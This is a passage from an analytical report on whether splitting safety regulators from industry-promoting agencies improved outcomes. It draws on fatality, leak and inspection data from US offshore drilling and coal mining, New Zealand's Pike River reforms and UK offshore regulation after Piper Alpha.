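| 2011–2012 | 17 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

A hearing can cover several topics, so the counts in the rows add up to more than the totals. In the fourteen years before the spill, Congress held at most one hearing that gave offshore regulation serious attention, and that hearing was mainly about drilling on land. Public opinion also shifted toward energy production. In 2001, Gallup respondents who put the environment ahead of energy production outnumbered those who put energy first by 16 percentage points, but by March 2010 those who put energy first led by seven. The spill restored the environment's 16-point lead within a month, but by March 2011 energy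 was ahead again by nine points.

The count of hearings may partly reflect a quiet period. Between 1975 and 2009, operations in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil, less than a third of what they had spilled in the previous ten years. Congress tends to ignore programmes that seem to be working. The hearings therefore show that politicians put little pressure on MMS over safety, but not that they would have objected to stricter rules.

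Carrigan also attributes the agency's leniency to the Clinton administration, which in the 1990s encouraged agencies throughout government to cooperate more with the businesses they regulated. MMS did so. The US workplace safety agency, which promotes no industry, also set up cooperative programmes in those years, so MMS's dual role is not needed to explain why it became more cooperative.

The best reply from the commission's findings is that political demand and a combined structure can act together. MMS had to turn that demand into lease sales and revenue, and its leaders knew that Congress would judge them on the results. The Cato Institute's sympathetic review of Carrigan's book notes that Congress nearly scrapped the agency a little over a decade after its creation in 1982, and that bringing in revenue helped to secure its future. The commission found that deep-water drilling grew and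 became more hazardous without a matching increase in oversight. In the two-task model, oversight falls behind in this way when the reward for promotion, B, rises in a combined agency. A separate safety regulator would not have depended on lease sales for its survival.

But the same politics could also have lowered the reward for safety, C, which would have affected a separate agency just as much. For example, the commission found that in 2003 the White House opposed an attempt by MMS to make companies report more indicators of risk. Officials in the combined agency wanted the stricter rule, and moving them to a new agency inside the same department would not have removed the White House's opposition. The commission seems to have recognised this. It called the government's first reorganisation of MMS a "significant improvement" that left deeper problems, and it recommended a safety agency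 whose head would serve a fixed term with more protection from politics.

Carrigan's evidence makes it hard to blame the combination of tasks alone, especially the combination of regulation with revenue collection. But it does not show that MMS would have regulated just as leniently if its safety staff had been separate from the staff who sold leases. Showing that would require evidence of how safety officials behaved when a strict decision threatened a sale, and the hearings and opinion polls contain none.

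### Quiet years and unexamined regulators

Inquiries are best at establishing a mechanism, such as the failure of NRC staff to pass on a warning about a stuck valve that they had in their files. They are much weaker at showing how often that mechanism leads to disaster. Suppose thirty industries have combined regulators and ten have separate ones, and each industry has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster over a decade, whatever its regulator's structure. On average, there will be three disasters under combined regulators and one under a separate regulator. Someone who read only the four inquiry reports would find a combined regulator in three of them and might well blame the combination. They would also need to know about the 36 industries without a disaster to see that the disaster rate was the same under both structures.

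Governments rarely set up inquiries into those industries. MMS had all three of its tasks for about 28 years before Deepwater Horizon, and no comparable spill occurred in the drilling it regulated. This is not strong evidence in its favour, because long periods without a disaster are common when disasters are rare. But anyone who attributes the April 2010 spill to the agency's structure also has to explain the earlier years without one, probably by identifying something that changed, such as the move into deeper water.

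Investigators also judge with hindsight. When James Watt, then interior secretary, created MMS in 1982, politicians and government auditors welcomed it. Critics who wanted to reorganise the agency before the spill worried mostly about unpaid royalties, and according to Carrigan their proposals would have streamlined the management of oil and gas and perhaps put all of it in a single body. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". After the spill, MMS's combination of tasks looked like an obvious mistake.

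Burgoyne's committee examined a combined regulator without a disaster to explain, which is rare, and most of its members approved of the arrangement. In 1990, a decade later, Cullen condemned the same department's inspections. Some of that difference may be hindsight, but Cullen also had better information. His inquiry had established what was wrong on Piper Alpha, so he could compare its findings with what inspectors had written about the platform a few weeks before the explosion. Burgoyne had nothing to check the inspectors' reports against. A government could get the same kind of evidence without waiting for an accident by sending a second team to re-inspect a random sample of sites. If it did this under both combined and separate regulators, it could see which inspectors missed more.

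## Mining: fatality rates before and after enforcement left the US Bureau of Mines

Between 200 and 800 people died in US coal mines every year in the 1950s and 1960s, so a large change in safety should be visible in the annual figures. The government separated mine inspection from the promotion of mining in two steps, in 1973 and 1978. Coal deaths per hour worked fell steeply in the 1970s, but mostly before the 1973 step.

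### Two laws and two moves

Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, after a decade in which more than 2,000 coal miners died every year. According to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, the Bureau's inspectors had no right to enter a coal mine until 1941. A 1952 law let them order miners out of imminent danger, but a company that broke a safety standard paid no fine, and the smallest mines were exempt until 1966. The stagnant safety record of the 1950s and 1960s is therefore weak evidence against combining promotion with regulation, because even a separate agency could have done little with those powers.

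In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and at the end of 1969 Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act. The act required fines for violations, four inspections a year at underground coal mines and two at surface mines, and limits on the dust that causes black lung (*A Scourge Returns*). The Bureau of Mines, which was still responsible for developing mineral resources, enforced the act for its first three years.

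In May 1973 the interior secretary, Rogers Morton, issued an order moving enforcement from the Bureau of Mines to the new Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (MESA), also in the Interior Department. The Bureau kept its research on mine safety. Congress passed no new safety law that year, so the effect of separation is easier to isolate here than in most splits. The 1977 Mine Act then moved enforcement to the Department of Labor and put all mines under one law, which made metal and nonmetal mines subject to the fines that coal mines already faced.

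### When coal mining became safer

The table shows death rates for all US coal mines. The figures up to 1976 come from MSHA's *Injury Experience in Coal Mining, 1976* (1978) and leave out office workers. The later figures come from MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* and include office workers, which makes the rates slightly lower.

| Year | Deaths | Per million hours worked | Per 1,000 miners | Per million tons |
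|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 643 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 1955 | 420 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 325 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.75 |
| 1965 | 259 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 0.49 |
| 1969 | 203 | 0.85 | 1.52 | 0.36 |
| 1970 | 260 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.43 |
| 1971 | 181 | 0.71 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 1972 | 156 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1973 | 132 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 1974 | 133 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 1975 | 155 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
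| 1976 | 141 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 1980 | 133 | – | 0.53 | – |
| 1985 | 68 | – | 0.35 | – |
| 1990 | 66 | – | 0.39 | – |

Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, compared trends before and after the 1969 law. They found no decline in the fatality rate among underground miners from 1950 to 1969 and a significant decline from 1970 to 1980. They found that deaths rose in the early 1980s, as the government loosened the rules and employed fewer inspectors. Weeks (1991) later credited the reforms of 1969 and 1977 with reducing both fatal injuries and exposure to dust. He wrote that review, *Occupational health and safety regulation in the coal mining industry*, while working for the United Mine Workers union, which had campaigned for stricter laws.

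Comparing two whole decades cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the split, because both came in the second decade. Annual figures distinguish them more clearly. From 1966 to 1969, coal mines averaged 1.01 deaths per million hours. By 1972, the Bureau's last full year as the enforcer, the rate was 42% lower. Two-thirds of the fall between the late 1960s and 1976 had happened by then, while the Bureau still both promoted mining and inspected mines.

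Regression to the mean explains only a little of the decline. Farmington made 1968 an unusually bad year, and Moyer (1973) notes in *Injury Experience in Coal Mining, 1970* that another disaster raised the rate again in 1970. But even excluding deaths from gas and dust explosions, the rate fell by about 37% between the late 1960s and 1972. Deaths from roof falls in bituminous mines, which produced nearly all the coal, dropped from 84 in 1970 to 49 in 1972.

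After the split, the fatality rate kept falling at about the same pace, by roughly 11% a year from 1972 to 1976 compared with 12% a year from 1969 to 1972. An advocate of separation could argue that the new agency may have kept up progress that would otherwise have slowed, because the easy improvements had already been made and the industry was hiring fast. The number of coal miners grew by 46% between 1973 and 1976, and MESA blamed rising deaths on the newcomers' inexperience. The coal figures cannot rule out this argument, but they show no change in the trend in 1973.

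### Economists who doubted the law

If the 1969 law did nothing, the split might explain more of the change in fatality rates. Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, concluded that the law had no effect on fatal injuries, although he credited a 1966 law covering small mines with some benefit. He compared the actual fatality rates of 1970 to 1973 with predicted ones and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

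That test is hard to pass in an industry where one explosion can move the national rate. In a rough version of it, a straight line fitted to the rates for all coal mines from 1940 to 1969 predicts 0.92 deaths per million hours in 1972. The actual rate was 0.58, which is 37% lower but not a statistically significant difference, because earlier rates had varied so much that the 95% prediction range runs from about 0.56 to 1.28. The 1973 rate would count as significantly lower, and rates continued to fall after Henderson's data ended. *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (1980) looked for breaks in the fatality rate after each of three federal laws. It found that the 1941 and 1969 laws had significantly reduced the rate, but did not credit the 1952 law with the same effect.

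Henderson also found that the laws of 1966 and 1969 drove many small mines out of business, and that the 1969 law significantly raised the price of coal. If small mines were more dangerous, closing them would lower the national death rate even if no surviving mine became safer. That decline would be an effect of the legislation, not of which agency employed the inspectors.

The economist Hal Sider (1983) attributed the fall in deaths per hour to higher productivity rather than regulation. This fits the 1970s badly, because output per hour fell from 2.40 tons in 1969 to 1.69 tons in 1976. A more plausible explanation for those years is that miners had fewer accidents because they worked more slowly. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that faster production raised injury rates, and that inspections lowered them while fines made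 little difference. The new safety rules may have partly caused the slower pace.

Deaths per million tons fell by more than two-thirds between 1950 and 1969, while deaths per hour hardly changed, because machines let far fewer miners dig the same amount of coal. Measured per ton, the 1970s look like the continuation of a long improvement, and the rate barely fell in the three years after the split, from 0.24 deaths per million tons in 1973 to 0.22 in 1976. Deaths per hour are the better guide to the danger each miner faced, but the case for crediting the split with the gains after 1973 depends on using that measure.

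### Coal compared with metal and nonmetal mines

Metal and nonmetal mines, which produce everything from silver to gravel, provide a check on the coal figures because their inspectors moved to MESA on the same day as the coal inspectors but enforced a weaker law. The 1966 act for these mines had no fines for violations and set no minimum number of inspections for surface mines, and its mandatory standards became enforceable only in July 1970. If the 1969 law made coal mining safer, coal deaths should have fallen before 1973 without a similar fall in the other mines. Both kinds of mine should have become safer after 1973 if the split had a large effect of its own.

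Most of the figures below come from an audit of MESA by the Comptroller General of the United States (1977), the head of Congress's audit office. The figures for inspectors, inspections and closure orders cover only metal and nonmetal mines. A closure order withdraws workers from all or part of a mine until the company removes a hazard.

| Year | Coal deaths per million hours | Metal and nonmetal deaths | Metal and nonmetal deaths per million hours | Inspectors at year end | Inspections | Closure orders |
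|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.00 | 165 | 0.31 | 72 | – | – |
| 1971 | 0.71 | 164 | 0.32 | 132 | 8,457 | 56 |
| 1972 | 0.58 | 234 | 0.57 | 140 | 13,021 | 216 |
| 1973 | 0.48 | 175 | 0.40 | 145 | 16,562 | 965 |
| 1974 | 0.45 | 158 | 0.34 | 211 | 21,841 | 1,938 |
| 1975 | 0.42 | 123 | 0.26 | 271 | 31,002 | 3,217 |
| 1976 | 0.37 | 113 | – | – | – | – |

Before the split, safety improved only in coal mines. Metal and nonmetal mines had between 164 and 195 deaths in every year from 1966 to 1973 except 1972, when a fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho killed 91. MESA gave a similar account in October 1973, five months after the split. In *Administration of the Mine Health and Safety Laws*, Day (1973) told a meeting of mining lawyers that the government had been fairly successful in reducing coal deaths, but admitted that deaths in the other mines had not fallen and said the agency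 wanted "new legislation with teeth in it".

The coal law also came with many more enforcement staff. In the 1976 fiscal year, MESA had 1,918 enforcement posts for coal mines and 563 for metal and nonmetal mines, or about nine per 1,000 coal miners and two per 1,000 other miners. Coal regulation thus had both stronger powers and more staff, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

Between 1973 and 1975, the death rate fell by 34% in metal and nonmetal mines and by 11% in coal mines. This is the best evidence in US mining that the 1973 split helped, since no new law for metal and nonmetal mines came into force at that time. The rise in closure orders, from 1.7 per 100 inspections in 1972 to 5.8 in 1973 and 10.4 in 1975, is also consistent with this. Closing part of a mine reduces its output, so inspectors might well be more willing to do it once they no longer shared an agency with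 the promoters of mining.

But the Sunshine fire came a year before the split, and the Department of the Interior linked the fall in deaths to the stricter enforcement and inspector training that followed the fire. The number of inspectors almost doubled between the end of 1973 and the end of 1975, but it had also almost doubled during 1971, under the Bureau, and closure orders had begun to rise before 1973. The government might have hired the later inspectors after the fire even without the split, or the split may have made it easier to fund them.

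The audit found other reasons for the improvement. When copper prices fell in 1975, one company laid off about 800 miners, most of them with little mining experience. Injuries and deaths at one of its underground mines dropped by 267 in a year, and miners with less than a year in their regular jobs accounted for 231 of that drop. Coal companies were meanwhile hiring novices, which made their safety record worse while layoffs improved the other industry's. Deaths also fell most in places that inspectors visited less often. Between 1973 and 1975 they fell from 40 to 21 at sand and gravel operations, but only from 49 to 43 in underground mines.

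The two series therefore make it very unlikely that the split caused coal's improvement in the early 1970s. They cannot show how much it helped after 1973, because no US mines remained under Bureau inspection for comparison.

### What auditors found inside the new agency

The Comptroller General's staff accompanied 54 MESA inspectors on visits to metal and nonmetal mines in the first half of 1976. They found that MESA was much busier than its predecessor but still held back by several of the same weaknesses. Inspectors found an average of 5.4 violations per inspection in 1971 and 2.9 in 1975, which could mean that mines were complying better or that newer inspectors were spotting fewer violations. About 40% of MESA's inspectors had less than two years' experience. Among the inspectors the auditors accompanied, those in their first year had cited companies under an average of 47 different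 standards, compared with 107 for those with more than three years' service.

Companies usually corrected a hazard when an inspector found it, but then let it return. Inspectors cited one underground mine 251 times in five and a half years for failing to remove or support loose rock. The company had little reason to prevent the next violation, because a notice carried no fine if the problem was fixed in time. Closure orders worked better for a while. The auditors identified eight cases where a mine's violation rate fell after such orders, but in six of them the rate had risen again by the first half of 1976.

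The quality of inspections also varied widely. At one open-pit mine, an inspector examined 14 of the 26 haulage trucks and rode in several, and the visit resulted in 36 violation notices for loading and haulage. At a similar mine, federal and state inspectors examined none of the trucks they passed while the auditors were present. They issued one notice, for a broken window on a bulldozer. MESA's guidance on applying the standards came from a July 1972 Bureau of Mines publication that the new agency had never revised. At least 359 proposed standards and definitions were waiting for approval.

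MESA could fix some of these faults itself, such as the old guidance, but not the lack of fines, so the auditors asked Congress to strengthen the law. Congress was already considering bills that would do this and also move the agency to the Department of Labor, and the two changes were made together.

Deaths are a more reliable measure than injuries for this period because the auditors also found that companies underreported injuries. One operation reported 99 minor injuries in 1974 and none in 1975, although its own records for 1975 listed 241 injuries that needed a doctor. MESA told the auditors that companies were probably failing to report 15% to 22% of injuries.

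### After the move to the Department of Labor

Coal is the better test of the 1978 move, because coal mines already had fines and frequent inspections. The sharp drop in coal's death rate came only after 1981, although MSHA writes that deaths "dropped sharply under the Mine Act". With office workers included, the rate fell from 0.64 deaths per 1,000 miners in 1976 to 0.53 in 1980, rose to 0.61 in 1981, and fell to 0.35 by 1985. The 1981 rise came when the regulator was more separate from the promoters of mining than it had ever been. Weeks and Fox link the rise to the loss of inspectors, which suggests that a separate agency still needs enough staff, though one or two bad years could also be chance.

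Black lung followed a similar course. In the early 1970s it affected about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years. Cases then fell sharply under the new dust limits, and by the 1990s the disease seemed to be disappearing. *A Scourge Returns* recounts how, in the early 2000s, a doctor who read miners' X-rays for the federal screening programme began to suspect that the most severe form was increasing again. By then, MSHA had been outside the Department of the Interior for more than twenty years.

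Fatality rates have fallen greatly over the longer run. Coal mining had 8 deaths among about 62,000 miners in 2025, or 0.13 per 1,000, a quarter of the 1980 rate. MSHA's *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025* lists 25 deaths among about 266,000 other miners, or 0.09 per 1,000. These figures are weak evidence of the 1978 move's effect, because nearly half a century of new equipment, mine closures and later laws, including one that Congress passed after several disasters in 2006, could also have lowered the rates.

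Whether mining deaths recently rose or fell depends on how one defines the year. North American Mining's *MSHA reported 33 fatalities in 2025* (2026) gives 33 deaths in 2025, up from 28 in 2024. But MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance*, which counts by the government's financial year, shows a fall from 31 to 28. With totals this small, a few accidents in one autumn can turn a fall into a rise. The rate of all reported injuries fell to 1.74, its lowest in ten years (Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026)).

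### New Zealand after Pike River

New Zealand reorganised its safety regulator after explosions at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in November 2010. The Department of Labour was the regulator at the time, which was roughly the arrangement the United States had chosen in 1978. A royal commission reported in 2012 that the department had too little focus and expertise in health and safety, partly because it had so many other functions. The commission was criticising divided attention more than the promotion of mining. By then the government had merged the department into a new Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, and the commission recommended a separate agency concerned only with workplace safety.

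When officials had to justify the change, they wrote in the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *A New Workplace Health and Safety Regulator* that it was "not possible to prove a causal link" between the regulator's structure and the country's safety record. Injury rates appeared to be about twice Australia's and almost six times Britain's, but the national statistics office had just warned of faults in its injury data. The officials expected later evidence to be hard to interpret too, because the government was also reviewing the safety laws and changing how inspectors worked.

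They recommended the new agency anyway, mainly because workers and companies had lost confidence in the regulator, which made its job harder. They also argued from organisational theory that a body with one task would be harder to distract, and noted that a regulator set up before the new laws could help write them. The government accepted the advice and opened the new agency, WorkSafe New Zealand, in December 2013.

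## UK offshore oil and gas: the 1991 transfer to the Health and Safety Executive

Britain moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) on 1 April 1991, less than five months after Lord Cullen recommended it in his report on Piper Alpha. Serious oil and gas leaks have since become much rarer, but HSE's figures start in 1992, so they cannot show how common leaks were under the old regulator. The government also rewrote the rules and planned to nearly triple the budget within four years of the transfer.

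### What moved, and what came with it

Hansard records that the Department of Energy transferred its whole offshore safety division to HSE, the Department of Transport transferred some staff, and the employment secretary became the responsible minister. Every offshore inspector in post on 31 March 1991 moved to HSE, according to Hansard's *HSE Offshore Division*. Tony Barrell had come from HSE in December 1990 to run the division while it was still part of the Department of Energy.

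So at first, mostly the same people enforced the same law from a different ministry. If that had lasted several years, it might have been possible to isolate the effect of the transfer, but HSE expanded too quickly. The table combines figures from *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) with figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

| | At the transfer | April 1992 | Planned for 1994 |
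|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 39 | 108 | about 200 |
| All offshore safety staff | about 100 | 226 | about 400 |
| Annual budget | £13 million (1990–91) | – | £35 million (1994–95) |

By January 1992 HSE had 82 offshore inspectors, of whom 38 came from the Department of Energy, 25 from other parts of HSE and 19 from new recruitment. The Kemeny Commission had found that the US nuclear regulator inherited some of its leniency along with its staff, but at HSE the inherited inspectors were a minority within ten months of the transfer.

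Ministers had blamed the old department's vacancies on competition for engineers. HSE's first recruitment campaign, advertised in March 1991, drew 533 applicants (Hansard, 1991). That suggests more money or effort could have filled some of the vacancies earlier, although many applicants may have been unqualified.

The Safety Case Regulations took effect in May 1993, and from the end of November 1995 no installation could operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted. The company had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and had cut the risks to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". In law this means that a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE could refuse to accept an offshore safety case, whereas large chemical plants on land only had to submit their safety reports. Further regulations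 in 1995 covered fire, explosion and emergency response.

Companies spent far more than the government. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) puts the industry's extra safety spending between 1988 and 1995 at £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion in 1995 prices, about half of it to comply with the safety case rules. The 19 companies that gave details did a quarter of their extra spending before the end of 1990, when the Department of Energy was still in charge. The largest early item was emergency shutdown valves, which stop the oil and gas in a pipeline from feeding a fire on the platform. The department made them compulsory in 1989, and the 19 companies spent £294 million on them in 1990 alone. A ministry that promoted offshore oil could evidently impose an expensive safety rule after a disaster, so any harm those valves prevented can't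 be credited to the 1991 transfer.

### Records that begin too late

The most useful precursor event to count offshore is a hydrocarbon release, an unintended escape of oil or gas like the one that began the Piper Alpha disaster. HSE grades releases as minor, significant or major. The data in HSE's *Offshore statistics* begin in 1992, so they provide no baseline from before the transfer.

Accident records go back further but have gaps. In 2000 the consultants Det Norske Veritas searched four databases for accidents on floating installations and found that none was complete, so the accident rate depended on which sources they used. They had no reason to expect better records for fixed platforms, according to HSE's *Accident statistics for fixed offshore units on the UK Continental Shelf 1980-2005*. HSE's later *Accident statistics for offshore units on the UK Continental Shelf 1990-2007* comes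 with spreadsheets of individual incidents from 1980 onwards. Researchers could use these to count accidents before and after 1991, but a regulator with twice as many staff would probably hear about more of them.

Deaths are less likely to go unrecorded, but one accident dominates the figures. With an offshore workforce of very roughly 28,000, Piper Alpha's 167 deaths average about 60 per 100,000 workers a year over the ten years before the transfer, excluding all other accidents. From 2012 to 2021 there were four deaths, according to HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022), or about 1.4 per 100,000 workers a year. A comparison that includes Piper Alpha will therefore show an enormous improvement even if everyday safety never changed, but leaving it out ignores the kind of accident that prompted the transfer. Gaps in the records also make it hard to calculate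 a reliable rate for the other deaths and major injuries of the 1980s.

HSE's figures leave out helicopter flights, which the Civil Aviation Authority regulates. Four crashes between 1997 and 2018 killed 38 people, according to Kemp and Acheampong (2020), in *Economic and Policy Perspectives in Health, Safety and Environment*.

No UK platform has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 35 years since the transfer. Before 1991, Britain had one such disaster in roughly 25 years of offshore production. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 35 years without another would be about 25%, compared with about 50% if the risk had halved. The record since 1991 is therefore mild evidence that platforms became safer, whatever the cause.

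### HSE's estimate of the risk

Because it lacked earlier counts, HSE compared calculated risks in its 1995 evaluation. In 13 of the safety cases it had received, companies had estimated each worker's risk of death before and after their planned improvements. HSE combined these risks with the number of people on each installation to estimate the expected number of deaths. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

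These were predictions by companies that needed HSE to accept their safety cases, which gave them a reason to present the final risk as low. HSE warned that the safety case rules were probably not the only cause. For example, companies were rebuilding the three old platforms partly for commercial reasons and had started some safety work on their own after Piper Alpha.

HSE's records of what its assessors changed are more direct evidence. By March 1995 they had sent companies 588 formal notes about problems that would or could prevent acceptance of a safety case. In a small sample, about 10% of notes led to tangible improvements, such as new equipment, and the rest produced only clarification or extra information. One owner stopped offering a drilling rig for work in the UK after failing to show that the rig's risks were tolerable. HSE argued that companies had also fixed other problems in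 advance because they knew it would check, which is plausible but hard to measure.

HSE commissioned researchers at Aberdeen University to interview managers at 21 companies. Nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. The researchers also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, and 72% said compulsory safety cases made them more confident that companies were controlling the risks. These answers concern the new rules and the inquiry rather than the change of regulator. The Department of Energy could have introduced safety cases too, although its record of inspecting Piper Alpha gives little reason to think it would have assessed them well.

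### What happened to leaks after 1995

Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, tested whether releases fell between 1995 and 2011 once other influences were taken into account. They sorted installations into groups by type, sea area, water depth and age, and counted each group's releases in each year, leaving out spills of products such as diesel and lubricants. In simplified form, their model is:

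log(expected releases) = a + b × year + controls + log(number of installations)

The last term turns the count into a rate per installation, so a group does not look dangerous just because it is large. The controls are the four characteristics used to form the groups. They matter because releases varied with these characteristics. For example, installations in more than 100 metres of water had about 70% more releases than similar ones in shallower water. A negative b means that releases per installation fell over time among otherwise similar installations.

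Acheampong and colleagues first used a Poisson model, in which the variance of the counts equals their average. The actual variance was almost four times the average, so they also fitted a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation. Releases fell by 3.2% a year in the first model and 3.6% in the second, both statistically significant. Compounded from 1995 to 2011, those rates amount to a fall of 41% to 44%. They also report a total fall of 21%, but this seems to come from misreading an estimate of 0.209 fewer releases a year as a percentage.

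The trend was no longer statistically significant in either model once Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price. The estimated yearly fall shrank to 0.8% in the Poisson model and grew to 5.1% in the negative binomial model. Oil prices rose for much of the period, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of time.

The fall also started late. Yearly estimates put releases per installation at 95% to 108% of their 1995 level up to 2004, and at about 60% by 2008–2010. (The estimate for 2011, nearly five times the 1995 level, contradicts the falling counts and is probably a data error.) The decline could be a delayed effect of the new regime, but the gap of about 14 years after the transfer makes later causes more plausible. Kemp and Acheampong give much of the credit to Step Change in Safety, a programme that the industry's trade associations founded in 1997 and that HSE and the unions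 later joined.

The model gives minor and major leaks equal weight, and the number of serious leaks fell earlier. Kemp and Acheampong report that major releases dropped from about 15 a year around 2000 to about six in the mid-2000s. Significant releases averaged 140 a year in the 1990s and 45 after 2010.

Even a perfect estimate of the trend would not reveal the effect of the transfer, because HSE was the regulator in every year of the sample. To estimate that effect, the model would need a variable equal to 0 under the Department of Energy and 1 under HSE. In this sample the variable would always equal 1, so its effect could not be separated from the constant, a. Suppose that installations averaged one release a year in 1995. The data from 1995 to 2011 would be the same whether they had averaged two in 1990, in which case the reforms may have halved the rate, or one, in which case the reforms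 may have achieved nothing.

Acheampong and colleagues attribute the decline to the safety case rules and the commitment of companies and the regulator. Their data cannot show the effect of introducing those rules either, because the rules were also in force throughout the period. Figures from the 1980s would provide a baseline, but the effect of the change of ministry would still be inseparable from the effects of the safety cases and extra inspectors that came with it.

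### Setbacks and recent figures

HSE aimed to cut major and significant hydrocarbon releases from 113 in 2001–02 to 60 in 2007–08, but they rose during part of that period. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes an industry with ageing equipment that was looking for new ways to cut costs. Major and significant releases rose again in 2009–10.

From early 2010 to April 2013, HSE's offshore division had at least 15% fewer inspectors than it needed, Energy Voice reported. At the end of that period it had the equivalent of 107 full-time inspectors, about as many as in April 1992 and little more than half the number planned for 1994. HSE then merged the division with its mines and gas pipeline inspectorates, although Cullen had wanted a division devoted only to offshore safety. One critic told Out-Law News, a legal news site, that this would stretch an already under-resourced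 department. HSE replied that offshore staff would make up more than 75% of the merged division and could draw on expertise from other hazardous industries. Separating the regulator from the industry's promoters did not guarantee it enough inspectors, as was also the case with US mines in the early 1980s.

Most outcomes have improved since 2012, according to HSE's figures. Specified injuries are serious injuries listed in law, and dangerous occurrences are reportable incidents such as releases and well or pipeline failures. The last two columns exclude spills of products such as diesel.

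| Year | Deaths | Specified injuries per 100,000 workers | Dangerous occurrences | Major and significant releases | All releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 164 | 359 | 47 | 105 |
| 2015 | 0 | 110 | 312 | 36 | 86 |
| 2018 | 0 | 71 | 223 | 26 | 65 |
| 2021 | 0 | 74 | 198 | 16 | 69 |

The government redefined many dangerous occurrences in October 2013, which means that column is not fully consistent. Some of the fall in releases also reflects lower oil and gas output. HSE's published rate was 67 releases per million barrels of daily production in both 2012 and 2021. The 2021 rate appears to include diesel and similar spills that the 2012 rate does not, and would be about 51 without them.

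More recent totals include those spills. Releases fell from 92 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, and significant ones fell from 27 to 19, with no major release in either year, according to HSE's unvalidated figures in the *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026). The *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 releases in the first quarter of 2026, including a major release of 500 kg of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

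Inspectors' ratings have been less encouraging. In 2024, when no offshore worker died, they rated 30% of the topics they examined as poor or worse, according to the training company Astutis. The figure for 2021 was 26%. HSE inspects weaker operators more often, so a change in which sites it visited could explain the difference.

### The European rule on separation

After Deepwater Horizon, the European Union adopted Directive 2013/30/EU, which requires member states to give offshore oil and gas safety regulation to an authority independent of economic development, licensing and revenue collection. Countries with fewer than six normally staffed installations need not separate these functions, but they must still prevent conflicts of interest.

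HSE already met this requirement for worker safety. But the directive also covers environmental damage from major accidents, and the energy department regulated offshore pollution. In July 2015 HSE and the department therefore formed a joint authority, now called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. HSE remained responsible for worker safety and the department's inspectors for pollution.

The department had moved licensing into a separate agency that April. In October 2016 the agency became a government-owned company, with the minister responsible for energy as its only shareholder. It officially operates independently of both regulators, but the pollution inspectors still come under the same minister as the licensing body, while HSE's offshore inspectors do not. Both sets of inspectors deal with the same companies and platforms, so researchers could check whether the pollution inspectors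 become more lenient than HSE's when the government is keen to increase production.

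## US offshore oil and gas: the 2011 split and the 2026 merger

The United States separated offshore safety regulation from leasing in October 2011 and merged them again in July 2026. Injuries and spills fell during the separation, but so did the amount of offshore work. Losses of well control, the precursor events most like the start of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, were about as common per hour of drilling during the separation as in the two years before it.

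### Three bodies in one department

In May 2010, a month after the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) split into three. Revenue collection was separated first, on 1 October 2010, according to the Interior Department (2011). Leasing and safety stayed together in an interim bureau until 1 October 2011. That bureau then split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which sold leases and reviewed companies' exploration plans, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which wrote safety rules, issued drilling permits and inspected rigs and platforms. Both answered to the interior secretary.

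Many of the same people stayed on. Michael Bromwich, who had run the interim bureau, became BSEE's first director. In *History of Operational Safety Awareness in the US Gulf of Mexico*, a memoir covering 1964 to 2014, Arnold recalls that the regulator's professional staff hardly changed through its renamings.

The interim bureau, which still sold leases, had already issued the two main rules that followed the disaster. One set tougher standards for well design, cementing and blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. The other required every operator to have a safety and environmental management system, a formal programme for finding and controlling hazards. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) calls the second rule potentially the most significant post-disaster reform and notes that MMS had argued for it for many years. Britain's energy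 department had likewise made emergency shutdown valves compulsory after Piper Alpha, before it lost responsibility for safety.

Hiring also began early. BSEE's *Performance Data Table 2024* (2025) shows that the average number of inspectors rose from 77 in 2010 to 103 in 2011 and 147 in 2017, so over a third of the increase came by 2011. The larger staff made slightly fewer visits in 2017 than in 2010, but companies were removing platforms, so visits per production platform rose from 1.2 a year in 2010 to 1.4 in 2017 and 1.9 in 2024.

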